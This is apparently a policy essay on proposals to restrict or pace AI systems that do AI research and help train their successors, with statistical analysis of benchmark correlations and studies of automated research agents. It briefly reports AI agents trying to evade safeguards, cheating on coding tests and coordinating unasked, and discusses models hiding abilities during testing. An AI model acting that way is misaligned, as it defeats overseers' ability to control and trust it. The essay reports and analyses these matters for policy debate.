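Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, has called for a similar ban. According to BOL News, he would forbid AI systems from independently developing more capable successors if this could take them beyond meaningful human oversight. In a post of 11 September, he discussed incidents in which AI agents had reportedly tried to evade safeguards, cheated on their tasks and coordinated in ways nobody had asked for. A company that catches an agent cheating on a coding test has good reason not to let it train its successor unsupervised. Amodei agrees about the extreme case.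 Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes him calling full recursive self-improvement "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do".

Supporters of this ban can accept that research ability rises with general ability and that no developer can remove it. They reject only step 4's assumption about the threshold, because they would set the threshold above anything a frontier model can do today.

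Khanna's ban may cover frontier models later, depending on whether it targets an ability or a practice. He describes the target both as AI that "can train itself" and as AI that human beings no longer train. A ban on the ability would make a frontier model illegal once it could run the whole training process, even at a company where people still ran it, while a ban on the practice would allow the same model as long as people took part. Bengio's proposal, as BOL News describes it, reads more like a ban on the practice.

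A ban on the practice would therefore stay effective for longer as models improve, but it would have to define taking part. Suppose a model proposes 200 experiments, runs them, picks the best and writes the plan for training its successor. An engineer reads a two-page summary and approves it. She was involved, but she oversaw very little if she could not have recognised a bad plan. Inspectors might instead require staff to explain every change to the training method, which would be a real constraint but would also slow research that companies already do.

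The most serious doubt is whether AI research becomes dangerous only once people are no longer involved. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) describes three stages and places the industry in the second. In the first, people do the research with help from AI; in the second, AI does most of the work under supervision; in the third, AI designs, trains and tests its successor with nobody involved. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. People were still in charge throughout. If progress can nearly double in speed under supervision, it may become too fast for anyone to oversee long before AI does the research alone.

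A high line works, then, only if most of the danger lies beyond it, governments notice when a company is getting close, and crossing it is difficult. If a lawful system differs from an unlawful one only in needing an engineer's approval, a company or a thief who had copied the model could cross the line in an afternoon by removing that step.

### Models built without the skill

Few people who use AI need it to do AI research. An accountant wants help with spreadsheets, and a radiologist wants a second opinion on a scan. If developers can serve these customers with models that lack research ability, that contradicts premise (2), the claim that nobody can remove research ability without damaging general ability.

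The idea of separable AI goes back at least to Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler expected advanced AI to be a growing collection of services rather than one mind that can do everything. Each service would be built for a limited task, and together they would cover whatever people wanted done. The work of developing new AI would also be split among services. Some would propose designs, others would train and test them, and people would direct the work. AI technology as a whole could then improve itself without any single system improving itself.

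Drexler also distinguished learning from competence. Software developers can separate the two by running a powerful learning process in the laboratory and giving customers only the resulting program, which does its job well but learns nothing further. People tend to think of intelligence as both, because a person who is good at something usually learned it and can learn more.

If AI came as separate services like this, a law could license or forbid the ones that design and train AI without restricting others, such as translation. Drexler wasn't proposing such a law. He thought automating AI research would drive progress in all the other services, and argued that this needn't involve a dangerous general agent. A country that banned the AI-building services would have to rely on human researchers to improve the rest, and would lose much of the speed he expected.

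Drexler expected the separation to follow from the way engineers build AI. Since 2019, however, companies have come to sell one general model that translates, writes code and plans projects, so developers would have to create the separation on purpose.

Knowledge is probably the most promising thing to withhold. In the comparison between speeding up training code and speeding up a video encoder, the work of rewriting the code differed only in the background knowledge it required. A model that had never seen machine learning papers, training code or the results of past experiments might write an excellent encoder but be unable to predict which changes to a training method hold up in a large run. Some experts at Toner and colleagues' workshop expected other fields to need special data of their own. If AI research does too, developers could leave that data out of training.

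Leaving out the knowledge works only if the model is slow to learn from what its users give it. Otherwise, somebody could paste a textbook into its instructions, and the model could learn from it as a good programmer would. This is Drexler's distinction again, but here the separation would make the model less useful. A lawyer wants a model that can absorb an unfamiliar contract in seconds, and a drug company wants one that can master last week's papers. A model that could do both would probably make good use of a machine-learning textbook as well.

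In 2025, Bengio and his colleagues proposed another kind of deliberately incomplete system, a "Scientist AI" that would form theories about the world and answer questions with honest probabilities, but would have no goals and take no actions. Such a system couldn't train a successor by itself, so it would fit well with a ban on fully autonomous self-improvement. It might still be very good at helping people choose which experiment to try next, so withholding the power to act would keep people involved in AI research without necessarily slowing them down.

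Withholding research ability from a model can work only if that ability depends on something developers can leave out or remove while keeping the model useful. The ability must also stay absent when someone retrains the model, gives it documents or connects it to another model. Scher concedes that current methods are not yet robust. Inspectors would also need tests that can distinguish a model that lacks the ability from one that has it but doesn't show it during testing.

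AI companies, which want the skill more than any other customer, would have to give it up too. Claude writes more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's systems, according to Freedom Bunker. A company could sell an incomplete model to the public and keep a complete one for its own researchers. That would protect against customers building a rival system, but recursive self-improvement is most likely to start inside the company. A law that relied on incomplete models would therefore have to cover models that companies never release.

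### A wait before a new model works on the next one

Fist and Khan report that more than 1,300 employees of American frontier companies have signed a letter asking the government to support work on ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Amodei's essay of 30 November 2026 proposes one such way. His proposal restricts how models are used, so premise (3), that the ban depends on what a model can do, is false of it.

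Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives the main terms of a rule Amodei proposes. For an initial 60 to 90 days, a frontier company could not use a much more capable model to advance its next frontier models, though it could use the model for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Amodei compares the rule to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. It would keep the cycle of models helping to build new models from speeding up out of control, and give people time to study a model before it helps to build another.

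Anthropic's voluntary 14-day version of the wait, for example, starts when the company finishes training a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Amodei calls the rule an experiment and says the company may lengthen the wait.

If the waiting period starts only when training ends, a company could use an unfinished model for research weeks before then. If the law applies only to models that are much more capable than earlier ones, developers could avoid it by advancing in steps too small to count. Legislators could deal with this second problem by comparing each new model with the last one that completed a waiting period.

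Entanglement is less of a problem for this rule than for a capability ban, and may even help it. The agency has to decide which models must wait. If research ability closely tracks general ability, ordinary tests of general ability will identify those models, so nobody needs a special test of AI research or has to prove that a model lacks the skill.

#### How much a wait would slow things down

Researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait, so the time they lose depends on how much better the new one is. If research goes *r* times as fast with the new model, researchers who wait *W* days lose *W* × (1 − 1/*r*) days of work at the new speed.

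| Research speed with the new model | Lost in a 14-day wait | Lost in a 60-day wait | Lost in a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times the old speed | 3 days | 12 days | 18 days |
| Twice the old speed | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| Ten times the old speed | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

The rule would thus slow research only slightly while models improve gradually, and most when a new model is far better at research, which is when people have most reason to want a delay. It would also limit how many models a year could each help build the next. With a 90-day wait, the limit would be no more than about four, however fast the models worked. A 14-day wait would allow 26, so it would hardly restrict development.

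Häggström, a mathematician who wants AI development to stop, says the 14-day offer nearly leaves him speechless. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would add at most 84 days to that process, and six 90-day waits would add at most about 18 months. The longer delay is in the middle of the extra "year or two" that Amodei called valuable in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the essay that began the series. Andrew Yoon of the AI safety nonprofit CivAI thinks progress would be too fast even with the longer waits. He says that nothing Amodei proposes would stop it from "dramatically accelerating", according to Common Dreams (2026).

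#### Why Amodei doesn't want a pause

Amodei rejects a full pause because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from it, and believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In his September essay, he argued that a slowdown is useful only if researchers have something to study. The models of 2023 were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have learned little from a pause then about controlling stronger ones. Today's models can do both, and he calls them "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

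In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi replies that the point about authoritarian states counts against a pause by America alone, not against one that China joins. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included everybody. He also finds no explanation of why Amodei believes companies can build the technology safely. The safety claim matters more to the argument for a waiting period, because a delay between models is enough only if people can find and fix problems during it.

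Amodei's concern about foreign competition also limits how long the waits can be. He says American laboratories are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If each new model doubled the speed of research, four 90-day waits would set American laboratories back about 180 days, all of a six-month lead. This assumes that Chinese developers keep their pace and don't depend on copying American models. Amodei wants tighter controls on chip exports to slow Chinese developers down, and longer waits would make his proposal depend more on either those controls or an agreement with China.

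#### What a waiting period needs to work

Someone must be able to tell forbidden research from permitted work inside each company. Many cases would be easy. An engineer may use the new model to fix the payroll system but not to redesign the training method. But suppose she uses it to write a tool that finds errors in training data. Cleaner data may make the next model both better behaved and more capable, so she could honestly record the job as safety work. If companies can describe most of their research as safety work, the exemption for such work would let most of their research continue.

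Amodei would rely partly on embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's, much as bank supervisors work inside banks. They could see what staff ask a model to do, which no test of the model would show. Zvi says that companies have let evaluators in but haven't given them all the access they promised, in part to protect trade secrets. An evaluator who can't read the details of a training method will have trouble judging whether a piece of work improves that method.

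The wait itself doesn't require anyone to judge how dangerous a model is, because it ends after a set time. Other parts of Amodei's outline do require that judgment. An agency would need grounds for extending a wait, and Amodei also wants regulators to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety. Diario TI notes that he gives no figures for these thresholds. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, argue that case-by-case regulation will fail because nobody knows how to determine a model's future dangers reliably. Common Dreams quotes their warning that companies could "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". This objection is strong against the thresholds, which bring back the problem of measuring ability, but much weaker against a fixed wait.

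A fixed wait also has to apply to every company near the frontier. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model "very substantial" in a race where American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. A company that waits 90 days while its rivals don't could lose most of its lead, and those rivals would keep using their models to help build the next ones.

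## How closely research ability tracks general ability across models

Premise (1) is that AI research ability rises with general coding and reasoning ability. The critics' case against a capability ban depends on this premise, which would also help Amodei's waiting period. Since 2023, several studies have compared many models' scores on many tests and found that the scores mostly rise and fall together. However, none of these studies was designed to measure AI research ability, so they support the premise only indirectly.

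### Correlation and the general factor

The correlation between two tests, written *r*, measures how closely their scores go together, on a scale from −1 to 1. At 1, the scores lie on a rising straight line, so you can predict a model's maths score exactly from its coding score. At 0, a straight line doesn't help you predict one from the other. To calculate *r*, a researcher converts each score into standard deviations above or below the test's average (a standard deviation is roughly the typical distance from the average), multiplies each model's two converted scores, and averages the products. Models that score above average on both tests, or below average on both, raise the correlation.

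In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a single general ability was responsible. Factor analysis, the method that grew out of his work, treats each converted score as a sum of two parts:

score = loading × general factor + a part specific to that test

A test's loading measures how strongly its scores depend on the general factor. If two tests have loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 and share nothing else, their correlation is 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. Researchers work backwards from the correlations to find loadings that would produce them, and add a second or third factor if one isn't enough. A related method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible.

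Finding a general factor doesn't prove that a general ability exists. Godfrey Thomson, another psychologist, pointed out in 1916 that people might instead have many small, separate abilities. If each test drew on a large selection of them, the selections would overlap and all the scores would be correlated. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) raises the same issue for language models. Their scores might be correlated because the models share a way of working things out, or only because they learned from much the same text and newer models are better at everything.

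### What the studies found

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), an early factor analysis of language models, found three factors in the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks: reasoning, comprehension and predicting the next word. The factors were only moderately correlated with one another, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.51. The average correlation between two tasks was 0.56. With so few models, the three factors fitted the data poorly by the usual statistical standards.

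In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) analyzed scores on 12 tests for a much larger sample of 591 models from a public leaderboard. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people taking intelligence tests. A single general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation in scores. They had expected four more factors for specific kinds of ability but found only one, which combined reading with specialist knowledge.

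The tests probably explain part of the difference, because similar tests make a general factor look stronger. Ilić and Gignac took most of their tests from one set of multiple-choice exams, and three of the 12 were so alike that their scores correlated at 0.98 or 0.99. *ADELE technical blog*, which describes another way of evaluating models, treats the conflict between the two studies as a sign that researchers are using factor analysis without the broad range of tests it requires.

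In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis posted online in February 2026, Kearns (2025) objects that the general factor is mostly a stand-in for model size, meaning the number of parameters, or values adjusted in training. Bigger models tend to do better at almost everything, so the effect of size may look like an ability if the analysis doesn't account for it. Kearns analysed 4,395 models on 19 tasks, such as detecting sarcasm and answering questions about a table of penguins. Ordinary factor analysis produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared, and larger models scored higher on it. Kearns then let size influence the abilities directly and allowed scores to rise along an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. This analysis produced three factors instead of a dominant one, and they accounted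 for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation.

This is weaker evidence that size created the general factor than it looks, because Kearns found almost the same three factors (41%, 37% and 14%) using the S-shaped curve with no information about size. So the dominant factor broke up mainly because of the curve. Kearns has shown that the number of factors depends heavily on how researchers model the scores, which is a good reason not to read much into whether a study finds one factor or three. For premise (1), the correlations themselves matter more, and every study found that they were mostly positive and fairly large.

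More recent data, with models closer to today's frontier, show the same pattern. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared models' rankings on different benchmarks (standard tests) and reports a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as coding or mathematics, and 0.68 for two from different categories. A model's rank in coding therefore predicts its rank in mathematics nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another coding test.

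### What the general factor leaves out

Models differ in ways that one general score doesn't capture. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the benchmarks behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many results into one score for each model. The first component gives every benchmark a positive weight and captures about half the variation. The second, which is only borderline significant, gives high scores to models that are good at long computer tasks but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

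Many models lack scores on many of the benchmarks behind these figures, so Epoch filled the gaps with estimates based on similar models, which may make the data look more orderly than they are. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, also notes that results collected from outside sources generally don't use the same testing software for every model. Some differences between models may therefore come from how they were tested.

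Krakauer found a similar division after removing the general factor from 19 models' scores on five tests. In what remained, coding grouped with school arithmetic, and competition mathematics grouped with graduate-level science. The two groups were negatively correlated, but this isn't good evidence that developers trade off coding against harder reasoning. Subtracting a nearly equal-weighted average from five scores forces the remainders to add up to about zero, so their average correlation would be about −0.25 even if they were pure noise. Krakauer's average was −0.24. The grouping itself may still be real.

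A split between coding and hard reasoning ability, if it is real, matters for AI research, which needs both. A model that was excellent at coding but weaker at hard reasoning might write training code well and still be poor at working out why an experiment failed. The tests used in the studies can't settle this. Burnell and colleagues, Ilić and Gignac, and Kearns included no tasks that required a model to write a program or carry out AI research. Krakauer's main analyses include one coding test, made up of short programming problems, and no test of AI research.

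Epoch's component analysis comes closer because it includes WeirdML, which asks models to solve unusual machine-learning problems by writing code. WeirdML's weight of 0.26 on the first component looks typical, since the other main benchmarks' weights range from 0.19 to 0.30. This is the best statistical evidence here for premise (1), but WeirdML covers only small engineering and experiment-running tasks and doesn't test whether a model can choose a research direction.

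By 2026, Epoch's index covered 59 benchmarks and 264 models. Epoch had added PostTrainBench, in which a model tries to improve a smaller language model by training it further, a task much closer to what researchers at AI companies do. However, Epoch calculates the index by assuming that all its benchmarks reflect one ability, so including PostTrainBench doesn't show that this is true for AI research.

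The older studies left research out because no model could yet carry out a research project. The newest models in Burnell and colleagues' study date from January 2023. Every model would have scored close to zero, and a test can't correlate with anything if all models get the same score. Models' results on AI research tasks now vary widely, so researchers could measure the correlation much better.

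### Models of similar size and age

Release date and size could inflate the correlations between models' scores, much as age makes foot size correlate with reading ability among primary-school children. Older children have bigger feet and have had more lessons, so the correlation should largely disappear among children of the same age. Epoch gives the example of METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Its measurements run from GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, to Claude Opus 4.5, from 2025, and almost any benchmark would rank those two models in the same order.

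Kearns checked the effect of size by predicting each model's scores from its number of parameters and correlating the prediction errors. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and a few pairs of tasks became slightly negatively correlated. Krakauer similarly compared each model's scores with those expected for its release date. The general factor's share of the variation fell from 90% to 77%, and the average remaining correlation was 0.71. Size and date each explain part of the general factor but leave much of it unexplained. Neither study controlled for both at once, and Krakauer's sample of 19 models is very small.

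Parameter count is only a rough measure of how much a company spent on a model, because two models of the same size may have been trained on very different amounts of text. Some of the correlation that Kearns found among models of equal size may therefore still reflect differences in spending.

The general factor may be weaker among recent models. Krakauer found that the first component's share on four tests was 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% for those released in the next six months, and 64% for later models. Krakauer links the fall to models trained to reason at length before answering. But the last group contained only four models, too few to confirm that anything had changed. Some of the tests had also become too easy by then, and when every model scores above 90%, the differences between them are mostly noise.

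A similar problem affects any comparison of frontier models alone. *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (2024) found that two benchmarks can agree closely over a wide range of models and hardly at all over the top few. Some of this drop is expected because correlations weaken when a sample covers a narrow range. Suppose the correlation across all models is 0.9, and a group of frontier models varies only a third as much in general ability as models do overall. The standard formula for a narrowed range gives a correlation of about 0.57 within that group, even though the relationship between the abilities hasn't changed.

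A weaker correlation between general ability and research ability among frontier models does not suggest that a narrow ban would work. The correlation is weaker because these models vary less in general ability, not because their research scores are further from what their general ability would predict. Five frontier models might rank quite differently on coding and AI research, and all five could still be far above the legal limit on research ability.

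Whether to remove the effects of size and date therefore depends on the question. A legislator who wants to know if next year's frontier models will pass a fixed limit should leave those effects in, because next year's models will be newer and probably trained with more computing power. The correlation among models of similar size and date is more useful for judging whether one of two companies with the same budget could end up with a good general model that is poor at research, though it only shows how companies' models have differed so far.

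### From a correlation to a ban

An example with made-up correlations shows how strong the link has to be before a ban on research-capable models covers most good general ones. Suppose a model is 1.5 standard deviations above average in general ability, and the law bans any model that is more than 1 standard deviation above average in research ability. Assume that both abilities follow the usual bell curve. If the correlation between them is *r*, then models with this level of general ability have:

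average research ability = *r* × 1.5

spread around that average = √(1 − *r*²)

At a correlation of 0.9, the models' average research ability is 1.35, with a standard deviation of 0.44. The legal limit is 0.35 below that average, or 0.8 standard deviations, so about 79% of the models exceed it if their abilities follow a bell curve. At a correlation of 0.7, the average is 1.05, barely above the limit, and the ban covers about 53% of the models. The last column of the table shows the same calculation for a model 2.5 standard deviations above average in general ability, which is more like a frontier model.

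| Correlation | Average research ability at 1.5 | Spread | Banned at 1.5 | Banned at 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 39% | 61% |
| 0.7 | 1.05 | 0.71 | 53% | 85% |
| 0.9 | 1.35 | 0.44 | 79% | Over 99% |

None of these studies measured the correlation between general ability and AI research ability, so we can't tell from the table which row is right. Epoch reports that individual benchmarks' correlations with its overall index range from 0.46 to 0.96, with a median of 0.90. These figures are somewhat too high because each benchmark contributes to the index. The bottom row may be about right if AI research behaves like a typical benchmark, but the top row may be closer if its correlation with general ability is unusually low.

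The critics' argument therefore holds up best for frontier models, the ones they apply it to. With the limit at 1 standard deviation, the law would ban 85% of the models in the last column even if the correlation were only 0.7. The argument is weaker for good models behind the frontier, nearly half of which would stay legal at that correlation. The result also depends on the limit. If it were 2 standard deviations, the law would ban only about 36% of the models in the last column at a correlation of 0.7, though still 72% at 0.9.

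A noisy test would let more models through because measurement errors lower the correlation between two tests, even if the abilities behind them are closely linked. Ilić and Gignac's tests were very reliable, partly because half of them had hundreds of questions or more. Among the six with no more than about 50, the average correlation was 0.63 instead of 0.73. AI research tests usually have few tasks, because each can take hours of computing. Suppose the true correlation is 0.9, a general test has a reliability of 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a research test has a reliability of 0.6. The scores will then correlate at only about 0.69. A ban based on the research test would let many more models through, including some that could do the research but scored too low because of measurement error.

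The example also treats standard deviations as amounts of ability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* warns that they aren't, because a small step in a test score can be a large step in what a model can do, or the reverse. A limit of 1 standard deviation is defined relative to other models, so it doesn't measure whether a model is dangerous. The average would also rise as developers released better models, so an actual law would need a fixed score.

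### When a developer tries to separate the abilities

Pupils who do well in French also tend to do well in chemistry. A school that stopped teaching French would still produce good chemists who knew hardly any French. The correlation comes from pupils who have studied both subjects, so it can't be used to predict what would happen if a school dropped one.

Every study of models' scores is limited to models built in similar ways. Most developers use much the same design, train on overlapping collections of internet text, and try to improve on the same well-known benchmarks. The studies don't identify any model whose developer tried to leave research ability out, so even a correlation of 0.99 wouldn't rule out a company removing that ability next year with little loss of general ability. Kearns acknowledges that the thesis gives no basis for causal claims and suggests that future studies intervene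 on the parts of a model linked to a given ability.

Epoch describes two possible worlds that would produce nearly the same scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, and a developer can only raise that one ability. In the "contingent" world, a model has many separate abilities and a developer has to work on each one, but the scores still rise together because customers want all of the abilities and companies pay to develop them all. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) likewise argues that a system can perform well across many tasks without having one trait that explains it.

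Premise (1) could be true in either world, but premise (2), that nobody can remove research ability without spoiling general ability, is much more plausible in the deep world. Even in the contingent world, a developer who stopped paying for the parts of research ability that other customers don't need might not reduce it much, because engineering is a large part of AI research and customers who want business software would still pay for coding.

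Epoch thinks the Claude models are weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on long coding tasks and this alone didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is perhaps better evidence, since they would have less reason to buy it if improving one ability improved all the others. But Epoch points out that training on one kind of task may still help a great deal with others.

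Burnell and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions scored higher on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) but lower on predicting the next word (−0.50). The sample was small, and developers chose which models to train this way, so the correlations don't establish that the training caused these differences. Few users would miss the ability to predict ordinary text, but AI research ability would be harder to give up if it depends on the same reasoning that customers pay for.

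Epoch suggests testing the two explanations with a benchmark for some unusual skill that models haven't trained on. If scores still followed general ability, this would favour the deep world. But outsiders don't know what was in the training data. AI research would be an especially poor choice, because companies already tailor their models to it, as Toner and colleagues observed. A company could test the explanations more directly by training two models in the same way, except that one gets no AI research material, and comparing them on both research and ordinary work.

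## What AI research demands beyond ordinary coding and reasoning

The studies of benchmark scores couldn't show whether AI research needs a skill that ordinary work doesn't, because hardly any of their tests involved research. If AI research does need one and today's models lack it, a law could ban models that have it without banning any current product. Researchers and AI companies have since tested models on AI research directly. Their results suggest that models can already do most of the engineering but are still poor at deciding what is worth doing.

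### Skills that coding tests leave out

A programmer fixing a bug knows she has succeeded when the program passes its tests, but a researcher looking for a better training method has to decide for herself which question to ask, what result would answer it and when to give up on an idea.

This kind of judgement matters more when experiments are expensive. If an experiment takes half an hour, a model can try 150 ideas and keep the best one without being good at guessing which will work. If each experiment took a month, trying 150 ideas one after another would take more than 12 years, so someone would have to choose a few in advance. A model also has fewer chances to learn from experiments that large, because companies run few of them and publish little about the results.

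Research projects also last for months, during which a researcher has to remember what she set out to do, budget her time and money, and notice when early results have undermined the plan. An accountant preparing a large company's annual accounts needs much the same habits, so this demand isn't unique to AI research.

Early tests of AI research mostly measured engineering. RE-Bench, from 2024, gave models and human experts seven machine-learning engineering problems to solve under time limits. PaperBench, from 2025, tested whether models could replicate published AI research. Both supplied the question in advance, and models have since improved rapidly at this sort of work. In CORE-Bench, a similar test, models rerun a published study from its code and data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that models succeeded at this about 20% of the time in 2024 and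 nearly always 15 months later.

### Research with a score to improve

Claude Opus 4.8, one of Anthropic's general models, did well at AI research when it had a score to improve. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes teams of five Opus 4.8 agents that tried to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in smaller models, such as lying, leaking private information and agreeing with a user's mistakes. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, and train the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the result on several tests of the misbehaviour.

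Each method was scored by how much of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result it closed. For example, a method that raised a small model's honesty rate from 40% to 70% would close half the gap. A method scored zero if the model's result on even one test did not improve. The program also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

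The agents' best methods reduced all ten kinds of misbehaviour, and also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on larger models. Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 safety researchers on seven of the ten problems. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours on average.

The comparison favored the agents. The human researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results, whereas the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The agents also had little to beat on three of the seven problems, where no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check for damage to other abilities.

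Chen and colleagues also compared 30 runs that started from a researcher's idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the two groups did about equally well. When experiments are this cheap, an experienced researcher's judgement about where to start seems to add little, because agents can find a good direction by trial and error. The agents didn't need to be inventive either. On the problem of models agreeing with users' mistakes, 98% of the agents' methods were versions of one known technique.

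The study also came close to having a model help build a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5, which scores slightly lower than Opus 4.8 on general ability, wrote training data for an unfinished version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best resulting model scored 65% on an audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. But Sonnet 5 was working to raise the model's score on that same audit, and the unfinished model had already received some alignment training. The experiment also aimed only to improve the model's behaviour, so it doesn't show that Sonnet 5 could make a successor more capable.

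### The same model without a score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested Opus 4.8 on two questions that no program could score. The questions came from papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public, so the model couldn't look up the answers. One question was whether engineers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control each by adjusting the model's parameters. The other was how to build an alarm for models that make predictions from tables of data, which would go off when new data had changed enough to make the predictions less accurate.

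For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model, extra computing for experiments and full web access. The original authors then reviewed its paper as they would a conference submission. One paper got a 2 and the other a 1, on a scale of 1 to 6.

The agents did all the engineering the research required. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. Before the experiment, nine of 11 collaborators predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

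The agents failed because of the choices they made. The agent working on the alarm tried six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours based on small tests. It then spent most of its remaining time on a paper arguing that no such approach could work, an inference the reviewer called "highly non-scientific". The other agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. Both spent less than half of their $3,000.

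An AI reviewer built into the set-up never accepted a draft, and it found many of the faults human reviewers later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started again with a better plan.

The two studies used the same model, so the difference in results must come mainly from the tasks and how people judged them.

| | Chen and colleagues | Kirgis and colleagues |
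|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Task | Reduce a known kind of misbehaviour | Answer an open question and write a publishable paper |
| Feedback | A score after each attempt | Written reviews of drafts |
| Time | Up to 48 hours, with about 30 minutes of training per attempt | Six days |
| Human yardstick | Ideas that researchers couldn't revise | The standards of a leading conference |
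| Result | Beat the best human idea on all seven problems compared | Clear rejections of both papers |

The results in the table were measured in ways too different to isolate the effect of judgement. A conference paper has to be original and well written, but an AI company may not care about either if a method works. Kirgis and colleagues also studied only two questions, and their reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Some of the team had publicly doubted that runaway self-improvement is near, and they acknowledge that this could have affected the study's design. The team couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had limited that model's ability to do frontier AI research.

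Still, the pattern probably isn't specific to one model. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. This agent made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending all $3,000 in just over two days with almost 100 hours left. In earlier work, members of the same team had found that an older Claude model could build and ship an iPhone app by itself, using a similar set-up. A model can evidently do useful commercial work like this while being poor at open-ended research.

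### What the companies report about themselves

Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on how much of their research is done by AI. The figures show a similar division between engineering and judgement, but the companies chose the measures and hold the data, so outsiders can check little of this evidence.

Anthropic has a long-running test of how much its models can speed up training code. Their average result rose from about three times the original speed in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach four times. Anthropic cautions that the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code was and doesn't predict savings in real training.

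Claude's share of the code Anthropic merges rose from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. This share is measured in lines of code, so a long routine file counts for more than a short change that fixes a failing training run. Anthropic's staff estimated in a survey that one of its models let them produce about four times as much, but the company expects the true figure to be lower. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined an earlier Anthropic report, also warned that people answer such surveys unreliably.

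Anthropic has tried to measure judgement as well. It found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude on an open-ended problem took an unhelpful direction. It showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. The best model's choice was judged better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

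The researcher chose badly at these moments, which favours the model. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was strong, models won only about 20% of the time. If those figures hold generally, replacing the researcher's choices with the model's would help only if the researcher chose badly more than about two-thirds of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is still evidence that models' judgement is improving, provided that Claude judges Claude models' choices fairly.

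Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude was "leading" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means that the model completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously, which would include finding the problem. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges that companies have no standard way to produce such figures and that using AI to rate AI's work is risky.

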